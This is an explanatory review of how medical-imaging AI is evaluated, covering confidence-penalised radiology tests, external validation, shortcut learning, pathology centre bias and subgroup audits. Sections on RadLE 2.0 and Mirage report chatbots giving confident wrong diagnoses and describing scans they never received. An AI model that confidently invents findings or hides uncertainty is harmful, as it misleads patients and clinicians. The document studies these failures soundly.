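The first test required each model to give a single diagnosis and did not allow it to express uncertainty. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the results could not show whether models were more accurate when they were more confident. The 2026 version, RadLE 2.0, allows the answer "I don't know" and asks for a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A high-confidence answer earns full points if correct and loses the same number if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

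Under these rules, a less accurate model can score higher than a more accurate one. Suppose two models read ten cases, each answer is worth 10 points, and both models assign full confidence to every answer they give.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong | 4 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 4 |
| Accuracy over all ten cases | 60% | 50% |
| Score | 60 − 40 = 20 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

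Model B wins because it made three fewer mistakes, at the price of one correct diagnosis. If p is the probability that an answer is right, the expected score from giving it is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is above zero only when p is more than 0.5, so a model should abstain whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. The size of the penalty depends on how harmful a wrong diagnosis is judged to be. If the penalty were 30 points, a model would have to be at least 75% sure for answering to be worthwhile. Model A would then score −60 and Model B 20.

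RadLE 2.0 tested 16 models on 200 cases. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A reader who answered every case with full confidence would need to get about 75% right to match the radiologists and 69% to match Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, nearly as high as the radiologists', but scored fewer points than Claude Fable 5. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a separate measure of when to hand a case to a human.

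The research team told The Decoder that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models trained specifically for medicine tried to answer almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. Telling a model to answer only when it is confident works only if its confidence ratings are lower for wrong answers than for right ones, but several of the leading commercial models also gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence.

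On hard cases, the best general models now come close to radiologists in raw accuracy but still clearly trail them when scoring penalizes confident mistakes. The models ranked include Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Their developers have since released newer models, and if progress has continued at its late-2025 pace, the gap could already be smaller.

### Whether answers depend on the image

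RadLE gives a model almost nothing except the image. Many other medical image tests are multiple-choice and include a description of the patient, so a model may be able to answer without using the image. Researchers can check this by testing the model without the image.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from two sets of medical journal questions, which cover skin photographs and pathology slides as well as scans. GPT-5's score fell from 81% to 68% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* but only from 87% to 83% on questions from *JAMA*. They also picked out 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66% of these right with the image and 38% without it, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

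The answer options partly explain GPT-5's success without images. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without images dropped to 20%, the score expected from guessing. The model had apparently relied on familiar combinations of questions and options, which may have appeared in its training data. The same change raised its score with images to 91%, because the wrong options no longer resembled anything in the picture.

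In another experiment, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, though they acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. A model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must still have used the image in many of the questions.

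Models may also describe images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about missing images in 20 subject areas. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time on average. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, including chest X-rays and brain MRI, 200 times each. Its answers leaned heavily towards disease, and common diagnoses included melanoma and heart attack. If a patient's upload fails without warning, a chatbot may therefore give an alarming diagnosis for an image it never received.

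Asadi and colleagues then showed that a model can score highly on a radiology test without seeing the images. They trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large test of chest X-ray reading, with the X-rays removed. On ReXVQA questions held back from training, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones, so a model's explanation does not reliably show whether it used the scan.

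More recent models still do worse on questions with images. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models the January 2026 Spanish entrance examinations for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best model answered 94.8% of the 839 questions correctly. The odds of a correct answer on image questions were 0.33 times those on text questions when the models received the image, and 0.11 times when they did not. A model that gets 95% of text questions right would therefore get about 86% of image questions right with the image and 68% without it. The images seem to have helped, but the models still did worse than on text questions.

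### Perception as the weak point

Radiologists scroll through hundreds of slices, adjust the contrast, compare the scan with older ones and mark important findings. In *ABRA*, Maksudov, Curran and colleagues (2026) built a simulated workstation to test whether models can do the same. The model controls an open-source image viewer through 21 software commands, such as moving to a slice or drawing an outline. It starts without a scan and has to request each image. The 655 tasks use public collections of chest CT and breast MRI.

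Each model received separate scores for planning (choosing suitable commands), execution (using them properly) and outcome (getting the right result). In one group of tasks, the models had to find and outline an abnormality on a chest CT. All ten scored at least 89% for execution, but between 0% and 25% for outcome. In a second version of the same tasks, a simulated detector supplied the type and location of the abnormality, and outcome scores ranged from 69% to 100%.

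Maksudov and colleagues conclude that perception is the bottleneck. This is probably right, though "perception" covers several skills here. Without the detector, a model must search the slices, recognise the abnormality and convert its position into pixel coordinates, and it could fail at any of these. Only half of ABRA's overall score depends on outcome, with 20% for planning and 30% for execution, so a model that chose and used every command perfectly but outlined healthy lung would still score 50%.

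In a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026, giving a model an expert's written description of the chest image raised its accuracy from 27% to 76%, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. The gain somewhat overstates the model's difficulty in reading images, because an expert description already contains part of the diagnosis. Someone who writes "thick-walled cavity in the upper lobe" has found the abnormality and decided which of its features matter.

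The weakness also appears outside medicine. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less on those questions than on text and symbols. More reasoning cannot recover a detail that the model failed to extract from the picture. GPT-5's flat results on RadLE match this finding.

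### A radiology model's examination results

One response is to train a chat-style model on radiology from the start. Harrison.ai did this with Harrison.Rad 1.5, which it trained on about 6.5 million studies to read mammograms and X-rays of most parts of the body. The published results are the developer's own. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was the only system tested to reach the pass mark in a simulated part of the FRCR 2B, a UK examination for radiologists. The company's researchers set the pass mark with the Angoff method, in which experts estimate how a barely competent candidate would do on each question.

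The previous version, Harrison.Rad 1, scored 51.4 out of 60 in an earlier simulation, and every other model the company tested scored below 50%. Between 40% and 59% of human candidates pass the real examination on their first attempt. Outside groups have evaluated the older model on drafting reports, but not on the examination. In a 2025 challenge run by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, evaluators found 65.4% of its drafts clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of reports by radiologists.

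The examination result is good evidence that specialised training helps with X-rays, but Harrison.ai chose the questions, the scoring software and the competing models. The score can't be fairly compared with RadLE until an outside team repeats the test on private cases. A pass also means less for software than for a doctor, because a doctor has spent years reading scans under supervision before sitting the examination. Mall and colleagues state that no regulator has cleared either version for clinical use.

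### From hard cases to routine reading

Most hospital scans are normal or show common disease, and RadLE deliberately leaves such scans out. Datta and colleagues therefore call the first version "spectrum-biased". Its results are useful for judging whether a chatbot can give a second opinion on a puzzling case, which is how some of the trainees they surveyed were using chatbots. The results are a poor guide to accuracy on routine scans.

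Suppose hard cases make up 2% of a hospital's scans. A model that is right on 30% of the hard cases and 95% of the rest is right on 93.7% overall. A second model that is right on 60% of the hard cases and 93% of the rest is right on 92.3% overall. The second model would score much higher on a test like RadLE but make more mistakes over a working day, though the mistakes it avoids might be more dangerous.

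A radiologist who can solve hard cases can safely be assumed to handle easy ones, but the same assumption is weak for AI models. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón compared how difficult each examination question was for people and for models, and found a correlation of only 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty. On the elementary questions that Kelly and colleagues set, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and slightly different versions of a question. Radiology departments need this consistency because they see the same common problems every day.

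GPT-5's 30% score on RadLE probably understates how well it would do on an ordinary hospital list. It tended to diagnose pneumonia or a clot in the lung when the image showed something rarer, and those diagnoses would be right more often among ordinary patients.

RadLE's selection rules required each case to have a specific diagnosis visible in the image, so a high score gives little indication of how often a model would raise a false alarm on a healthy person's scan. The model also doesn't have to search a full scan, but it lacks the patient's history and earlier images, which radiologists normally have. Measuring routine performance requires complete scans from an unselected series of ordinary patients, including normal ones.

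## Retrospective tests at other hospitals and on other scanners

Hospitals store large numbers of ordinary scans, along with records of what later happened to the patients. In a retrospective study, researchers run the software on these scans and compare its output with the eventual diagnoses. The most demanding version, external validation, tests a finished model on patients from institutions that supplied no training data. External validation is fairly cheap and puts no patient at risk, and accuracy is often lower than in the developer's own tests.

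### Why accuracy changes at a new hospital

A new hospital's images may look different, its patients may have a different mix of diseases, and its doctors may use a different standard for making a diagnosis. These changes affect different measures, so the hospital can't tell what to fix from a drop in AUROC alone.

A change in image appearance can cause more false alarms or more missed cases without changing the AUROC. Suppose a model's scores for healthy patients follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for diseased patients follow the same curve centred on 2.56. With the threshold at 1.28, sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and the AUROC is 0.965. A new scanner produces slightly brighter images, which raises every score by 0.5. The AUROC stays the same because the ranking of patients does not change. But at the old threshold, specificity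 falls to 78%, and false alarms rise from 100 to 218 per 1,000 healthy patients. If the scanner instead lowered every score by 0.5, the software would miss 22% of diseased patients rather than 10%.

Moving the threshold by 0.5 corrects either error. But a scanner that blurs the signs of disease makes the two curves overlap more, and changing the threshold can't reduce that overlap.

A change in prevalence works differently. If the disease is rarer but each case looks the same, AUROC, sensitivity and specificity all hold, and only the probabilities go wrong. With odds defined as p ÷ (1 − p), the correction is

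new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new hospital ÷ odds of disease at the old one)

A model that is well calibrated at a hospital where 34.2% of chest X-rays show pneumonia will overestimate the risk at a hospital where 1.2% do. If it gives a patient at the second hospital a 50% chance of pneumonia, the actual chance is about 2.3%. The second hospital can correct for this with a simple form of recalibration if it knows its own prevalence.

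Recalibration does not help when the new patients have milder disease. If software catches 95% of advanced tumours and 60% of early ones, its sensitivity is 88% at a hospital where 80% of tumours are advanced, but 70.5% at a screening clinic where 30% are. The software is no worse at finding either kind of tumour at the clinic.

Differences in labelling can cause a similar drop even when the patients are the same. Suppose software flags 90 of 100 patients with definite pneumonia. A second research team also counts 60 patients whose reports list pneumonia as possible, of whom the software flags 20. Measured sensitivity falls from 90% to 69%. Lowering the threshold in response would be a mistake if the possible cases don't need treatment.

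| What changes | AUROC | Calibration | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores move by the same amount | Unchanged | Wrong | Sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions |
| Images show the disease less clearly | Falls | Usually wrong | More errors, which no new threshold fully removes |
| Disease is rarer, cases look the same | Unchanged | Probabilities too high | Same sensitivity and specificity, but fewer alarms are right |
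| Cases are milder | Falls | Usually wrong | Sensitivity falls |
| Labels include doubtful cases | Usually falls | Probabilities too low | Measured sensitivity falls |

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

In real data these changes are mixed together. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran what they believed was the first test of whether neural networks for radiology work at outside hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same kind of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia.

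| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

When Zech and colleagues pooled the NIH and Mount Sinai test images, the network trained on both scored 0.931, far above its result at either hospital alone. The pooled score was higher because pneumonia labels were much more common at Mount Sinai, appearing on 34.2% of images compared with 1.2% at NIH. As a result, about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without analyzing the lungs, scored 0.861.

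A network can use this shortcut only if it can identify where an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it got only 12 of 22,062 NIH images and two of 8,388 Mount Sinai images wrong. One clue was a metal token that staff place at the edge of the image to mark left or right. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would not have prevented identification.

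The best evidence that the networks exploited the difference in pneumonia prevalence between hospitals comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied that difference. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, with pneumonia in 5% overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on pooled test images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana, which was outside the training data. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai (9.9% prevalence, against 0.1% at the other hospital), the pooled AUROC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUROC fell to 0.641.

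Developers often respond to such results by training on data from more hospitals. The table provides some support for this, since the network trained on both hospitals did best in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The controlled experiment suggests that adding hospitals with very different disease rates also gives the network a shortcut, unless developers balance the rates or otherwise account for them.

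Building a separate model for each hospital does not avoid the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%).

Some of the difference between hospitals probably came from labelling. Zech and colleagues' text software marked a Mount Sinai image positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used. Most Mount Sinai images also came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. We can't tell from the study how much each of these causes contributed.

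Zech and colleagues reset the threshold at each hospital to catch about 95% of cases, so their study does not test a fixed threshold. Even with this adjustment, the Mount Sinai model's specificity was 43% at Mount Sinai, 18% at NIH and 9% in Indiana. Calibration was very poor. The calibration slope, which should be 1, was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model on NIH images and 10.4 for the NIH model on Mount Sinai images.

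### The COVID-19 models of 2020

Many COVID-19 models had an extreme version of the same fault because images of the disease were scarce. Their developers took all the positive X-rays from one collection and all the negative ones from another. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) calls this "worst-case confounding" because any consistent difference between the two collections, medical or not, predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

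DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models of this type to see what they had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; journal version 2021). Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, many of them taken from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative images from NIH. A network trained on it had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-back images from the same sources but 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the network lost about half of its advantage over chance. They then trained a network on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region and seemed less likely to differ in irrelevant ways. The drop was larger, from 0.995 to 0.70.

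DeGrave and colleagues next swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, without changing the lungs. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping randomly chosen patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

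The researchers found little support for other explanations of the drop. Simpler networks, which might be less prone to learning such clues, had the same gap. The Spanish positives were identified by laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that external validation can miss shortcuts that exist at every hospital. On images from new hospitals, networks could still detect whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or the reverse, and sicker patients more often have the front-to-back view. Zech and colleagues gave the example of a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube, do well at many hospitals, and still miss the condition in newly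 arrived, untreated patients. A good external result is therefore strong evidence against shortcuts specific to one hospital, but weaker evidence that the model detects the disease itself. Editing images, or testing only patients without the suspected clue, can help strengthen that evidence.

Such weaknesses were common in research published at the time. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) reviewed models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays or CT. The search found 2,212 records, and 61 studies were reviewed in detail after screening for relevance and adequate documentation. The reviewers judged none of the models potentially fit for clinical use.

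Of the 61 studies, 47 tested only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported external validation, but one of those tested by mistake on images also used for training. Roberts and colleagues rated 45 studies at high risk of bias because of how they chose patients. Several used children as the healthy comparison group, which lets a model score well by telling children from adults.

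Better data collection removes some of these clues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect differences in image sharpness and contrast between positive and negative cases. The paper reports such differences in COVIDx, an early collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. The networks detect only differences in sharpness and contrast, so a collection without them may still contain other shortcuts, such as markers or patient position.

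Accuracy can also change over time at one hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two sets of patients from the same institution. The AUROC was 0.76 on the set ending in February 2021 and 0.67 on the set ending in January 2022. Vaccination, new variants and changes in who got an X-ray could all have contributed. A hospital's validation result may therefore not hold a year later.

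### Whether foundation models solved the problem

Zech and DeGrave used networks pretrained on everyday photographs. Foundation models can still learn differences between hospitals, even though they train on far more medical images, collected at many hospitals. Self-supervised learning trains a model to pick up any recurring pattern, and the effects of a laboratory's stain and scanner recur on every slide it produces.

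Pathology has the most direct evidence. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, used ten models to compute features for 2,000 small tissue patches from five cancer types and five centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features. Their robustness index divides the number of these neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2.

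A simple classifier using features from another model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time. When Phikon-v2's features led to the wrong cancer type, more than 95% of the closest patches responsible for the error came from the same centre as the misclassified patch, compared with 20% expected by chance.

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a public benchmark, PathoROB, which covers 34 medical centres. Its version of the index counts two kinds of neighbour, those of the same tissue class from other centres and those of a different class from the same centre, and gives the first kind as a share of the total. The index runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the two kinds are equally common. The 20 models tested scored from 0.463 to 0.877, according to the prostate cancer benchmark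 paper *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of the work. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69).

analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes an example in which a model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because the hospital it came from had supplied almost only healthy samples.

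An average can hide such cases. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, therefore scored each image separately. For each one they measured the average distance, in feature space, to its five nearest neighbours of the same class from other hospitals (a) and to its five nearest neighbours of a different class from its own hospital (b). The margin is

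margin = (b − a) ÷ (b + a)

Grisi and colleagues tested 20 models on images of lymph-node tissue, with and without cancer, from five Dutch hospitals. Simple classifiers could recover the presence of cancer from every model with 93% to 99% accuracy, and the hospital with 91% to 100%. The models differed in whether disease or hospital had more influence on which images they treated as alike. A positive margin means that disease did, and a negative margin means that the hospital did. The typical margin was positive for 13 models, but the share of images with a margin of zero or less ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L.

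A version of DINOv2 trained on everyday photographs had a higher typical margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models, though it separated cancer from normal tissue less accurately than any of them. Some models seem to have learned features of both cancer and individual laboratories from specialised pretraining.

These measurements concern features, and a good classifier might not use the hospital signal in them. Grisi and colleagues checked this by training classifiers on data in which the hospital was an increasingly reliable clue to the diagnosis. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 at the hospitals used for training and 0.64 to 0.85 at others. So the hospital signal matters when the training data link it to the diagnosis, as happens when hospitals treat different patients.

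A model's robustness also depends on the task. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* covers 14 diagnoses, including sarcomas (cancers of bone and soft tissue) and conditions that resemble them. The researchers scanned the same slides on three machines, trained classifiers on each machine's images, and tested them on images from one of the machines. When the training and test scanners differed, accuracy fell noticeably for several models, including CONCH-v1.5, but stayed high for TITAN and UNI-v2. Grisi and colleagues' rankings were nearly the reverse. CONCH-v1.5 was among the steadiest models on lymph nodes, while TITAN lost about 19% of its above-chance accuracy in the shortcut test on prostate biopsies. The sarcoma comparison is small, with eight cases per diagnosis, but a hospital should still be wary of choosing a model by its robustness ranking in someone else's study.

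Some systems do transfer well. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* describes a tumour-outlining model whose average Dice score stayed between 82.9 and 84.6 points when the researchers scanned one set of slides on five scanners.

Radiology has less evidence of this kind. Vergara-Richart and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed were inconsistent in reporting tests across centres and scanners.

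The usual remedy in pathology is harmonization, which makes data from different laboratories look alike. Stain normalization recolours every slide to a common standard, and batch correction removes hospital-related patterns from the features. Kömen and colleagues combined the two and still found drops in accuracy between centres. Both methods also work less well when hospital and disease are correlated. If all the cancer cases come from one hospital, the methods cannot separate differences caused by the hospital from those caused by the disease, and may remove signs of the cancer.

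A newer approach retrains the encoder. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's features for the Dutch lymph-node images clustered by hospital, with no relation to cancer. Fine-tuning made them cluster by the presence of cancer, with almost no relation to hospital, even though it used no images from any of the five hospitals.

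The improvement was uneven. The original Phikon rose only from 0.01 to 0.24 on those images, so differences between hospitals still dominated its features. Average scores on 63 diagnostic and prognostic tasks rose modestly, from 54.9 to 56.6, which suggests that the models had not lost information about disease. Most of the researchers work for Waiv, which released two of the improved models, and an outside test on patients from new hospitals would be more convincing than benchmarks. *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues, 2026) reports encouraging results from training a small adapter on heavily distorted images, which takes less computation.

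A hospital can also fine-tune a model on images from its own patients. This can help with an unfamiliar scanner, but the model may then learn local shortcuts, like the difference between ward and emergency machines at Mount Sinai. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the earlier external results no longer describe the model in use. The hospital then needs to test the model on its own patients whose images were not used for fine-tuning.

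### PANDA: pancreatic cancer on CT without contrast

Models often transfer poorly to other hospitals and scanners, but not always. Doctors seldom expect to find pancreatic cancer on CT without contrast, because the tumour and the healthy pancreas look almost equally bright. In *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023) trained a model called PANDA to find it on these scans, using 3,208 patients from a single centre. Experts outlined the tumours on contrast-enhanced scans, and software mapped the outlines onto the same patients' non-contrast scans, so the model could learn from borders that a person can hardly see.

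Cao and colleagues then tested PANDA on 6,239 patients from ten centres. The AUROC for detecting pancreatic lesions was between 0.986 and 0.996. When both read plain CT, PANDA beat the average radiologist at identifying the most common type of pancreatic cancer, by 34.1 percentage points in sensitivity and 6.3 in specificity. PANDA did much better than the pneumonia models, although it too was trained at one centre. The fixed brightness scale of CT may have helped. The outlines used in training may also have helped, because they tie the training signal to the tumour and make the model less likely to rely on clues at the edge of the image.

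Patients collected from specialist centres are far more likely to have tumours than those on a hospital's daily list, so the next test used 20,530 consecutive patients. Sensitivity for pancreatic lesions was 92.9% and specificity was 99.9%, or about one false alarm per 1,000 people without a lesion.

For a rare disease, a small drop in specificity can greatly increase the share of alarms that are false. If 0.5% of patients have a lesion, 82% of alarms are correct at a specificity of 99.9%, but only 32% are at 99%. A shift in image appearance could cause that drop without noticeably changing the AUROC, so a hospital adopting such software needs to check the false-alarm rate on its own scanners at the threshold it will use. Even if the software is accurate on consecutive scans, only a prospective study with follow-up can show whether acting on its alarms would find cancers early enough to help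 patients live longer.

### Patients who never had the confirming test

Even a consecutive series needs a reliable diagnosis for each patient, but doctors order confirming tests mostly for people they already suspect are ill. If a study includes only patients who had those tests, verification bias distorts its accuracy figures.

In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) tested a commercial chest X-ray product, hChestXR, on 920 patients at an emergency department in Türkiye, and used CT to determine who had each of eight findings. The study's strengths are that CT is a much firmer reference than another reading of the X-ray, and that the manufacturer's threshold stayed fixed throughout. Sensitivity ranged from 58.0% for fluid in the lung tissue to 90.8% for pneumothorax (air around the lung). Specificity was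 at least 94.6% for every finding.

But every patient had undergone CT within four hours of the X-ray, and 75% of them had at least one of the findings. Emergency doctors could also see the software's output, so an alert may have prompted some of the CT scans. That can distort the results. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, doctors order CT for 60% of those the software flags and 20% of the rest.

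| | All patients | Patients who had CT |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Diseased, not flagged | 150 | 30 |
| Healthy, flagged | 475 | 285 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 9,025 | 1,805 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 87.5% |
| Specificity | 95% | 86.4% |

The study leaves out most of the cases the software missed because those patients never had CT. This makes sensitivity look much better than it is and specificity look worse. If researchers know what share of flagged and unflagged patients had CT, they can correct for this by dividing each group's count by its CT rate, which gives 210 ÷ 0.6 = 350 detected cases and 30 ÷ 0.2 = 150 missed cases. The correction assumes that, within each group, patients with and without the disease were equally likely to get CT, which is doubtful when doctors choose patients based on symptoms.

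Damar and Yaman could not attempt it because their data did not include the total number of chest X-rays taken in the period. They name verification bias as a limitation and restrict their conclusions to patients selected for CT. The direction of the error is hard to guess, partly because CT also reveals small nodules and cracked ribs that no reader could see on an X-ray, and counting these as misses lowers sensitivity.

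A study can avoid much of the problem by giving CT scans to a random sample of the unflagged patients, where the radiation is justifiable, or by following all the unflagged patients long enough for serious disease to become apparent.

### How many patients a test needs

Rare diseases make external tests large. To estimate a sensitivity s to within d either way, with 95% confidence, a study needs about

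n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ d²

patients who have the disease. For a sensitivity of 95% and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0009, or 203 patients. If 0.5% of scans show the disease, researchers must collect about 40,600 consecutive scans to expect that many. A series of 20,000 would contain about 100 cases and give a margin of roughly 4 points.

The formula also depends on a guess about the sensitivity. If the true sensitivity turns out to be 80%, 203 cases give a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points. The Indiana test in the pneumonia study had too few cases. Its 3,807 X-rays included 39 with pneumonia, and the models caught 38 of them, a sensitivity of 97.4%. But the confidence interval runs from 86.5% to 99.9%, so the models could be excellent for screening or could miss more than one case in eight.

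Researchers often search hospital records for known cases and add a sample of normal scans. They can reach 203 cases quickly this way, but the records include only the cases doctors found, so the test may leave out faint tumours that doctors missed.

These numbers are for a single overall estimate. A hospital group that wants the same precision for each of three makes of scanner needs 609 cases in total, or about 121,800 consecutive scans if each make is used for a third of them.

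## Performance audits across patient groups

A model can pass an external test and still miss more disease in some patients than in others, because a single accuracy figure averages over everyone. An audit across patient groups measures accuracy separately for each sex, age band, ethnic group, insurance type or country.

### How an audit works

The auditor fixes one threshold for all patients, since hospitals normally run software that way, then compares sensitivity, false alarms and calibration between groups. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) show how two groups with the same AUROC can have different error rates at one threshold. They trained a network on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, to detect pleural effusion, and set the threshold so that 20% of all scans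 without an effusion would cause a false alarm.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 71% |
| Missed per 1,000 scans with an effusion | 230 | 290 |
| False alarms per 1,000 scans without one | 210 | 160 |

The network ranks scans about equally well in both groups, but Black patients' scores are lower overall, so fewer of their scans cross the threshold. Glocker and colleagues say most such shifts mean a model performs differently, but not worse, on a group. The difference still matters if the software sets the order in which scans are read, because a missed effusion can delay treatment.

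Equalizing error rates across groups can conflict with calibration. In this test set, 41% of White patients' scans showed an effusion, compared with 33% of Black patients' scans. Suppose the hospital adjusted the thresholds until both groups had 77% sensitivity and a 20% false-alarm rate. A positive result would then be right 73% of the time for White patients and 65% of the time for Black patients. When prevalence differs, imperfect software generally cannot equalize both the error rates and how often a positive or negative result is right, so the auditor has to decide which matters more for the task.

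### Early findings on underdiagnosis and race

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom a model classifies as healthy. They trained networks on three US collections totaling 707,626 chest X-rays. In MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. In the NIH collection, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, although the figure for patients over 80 came from only 37 images.

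Groups with more missed disease also had fewer healthy patients wrongly called ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, because random errors would have raised both rates. But a single threshold that suits two groups differently can produce the same pattern, as in the table above. Which groups fared worse also depended on the measure. A "no finding" result tended to be more reliable for women and younger patients than for men and older ones, because fewer young patients were ill.

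One suspicion was that the models could tell which group a patient belonged to. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally cannot do. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms. The obvious explanations did not account for these results. Age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.65, and the networks could usually predict race almost as well from one ninth of a chest X-ray as from the whole image.

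Ultrasound may be an exception. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound at new institutions. Their predictions of race were weaker, transferred poorly and seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

### Fairness corrections at new hospitals

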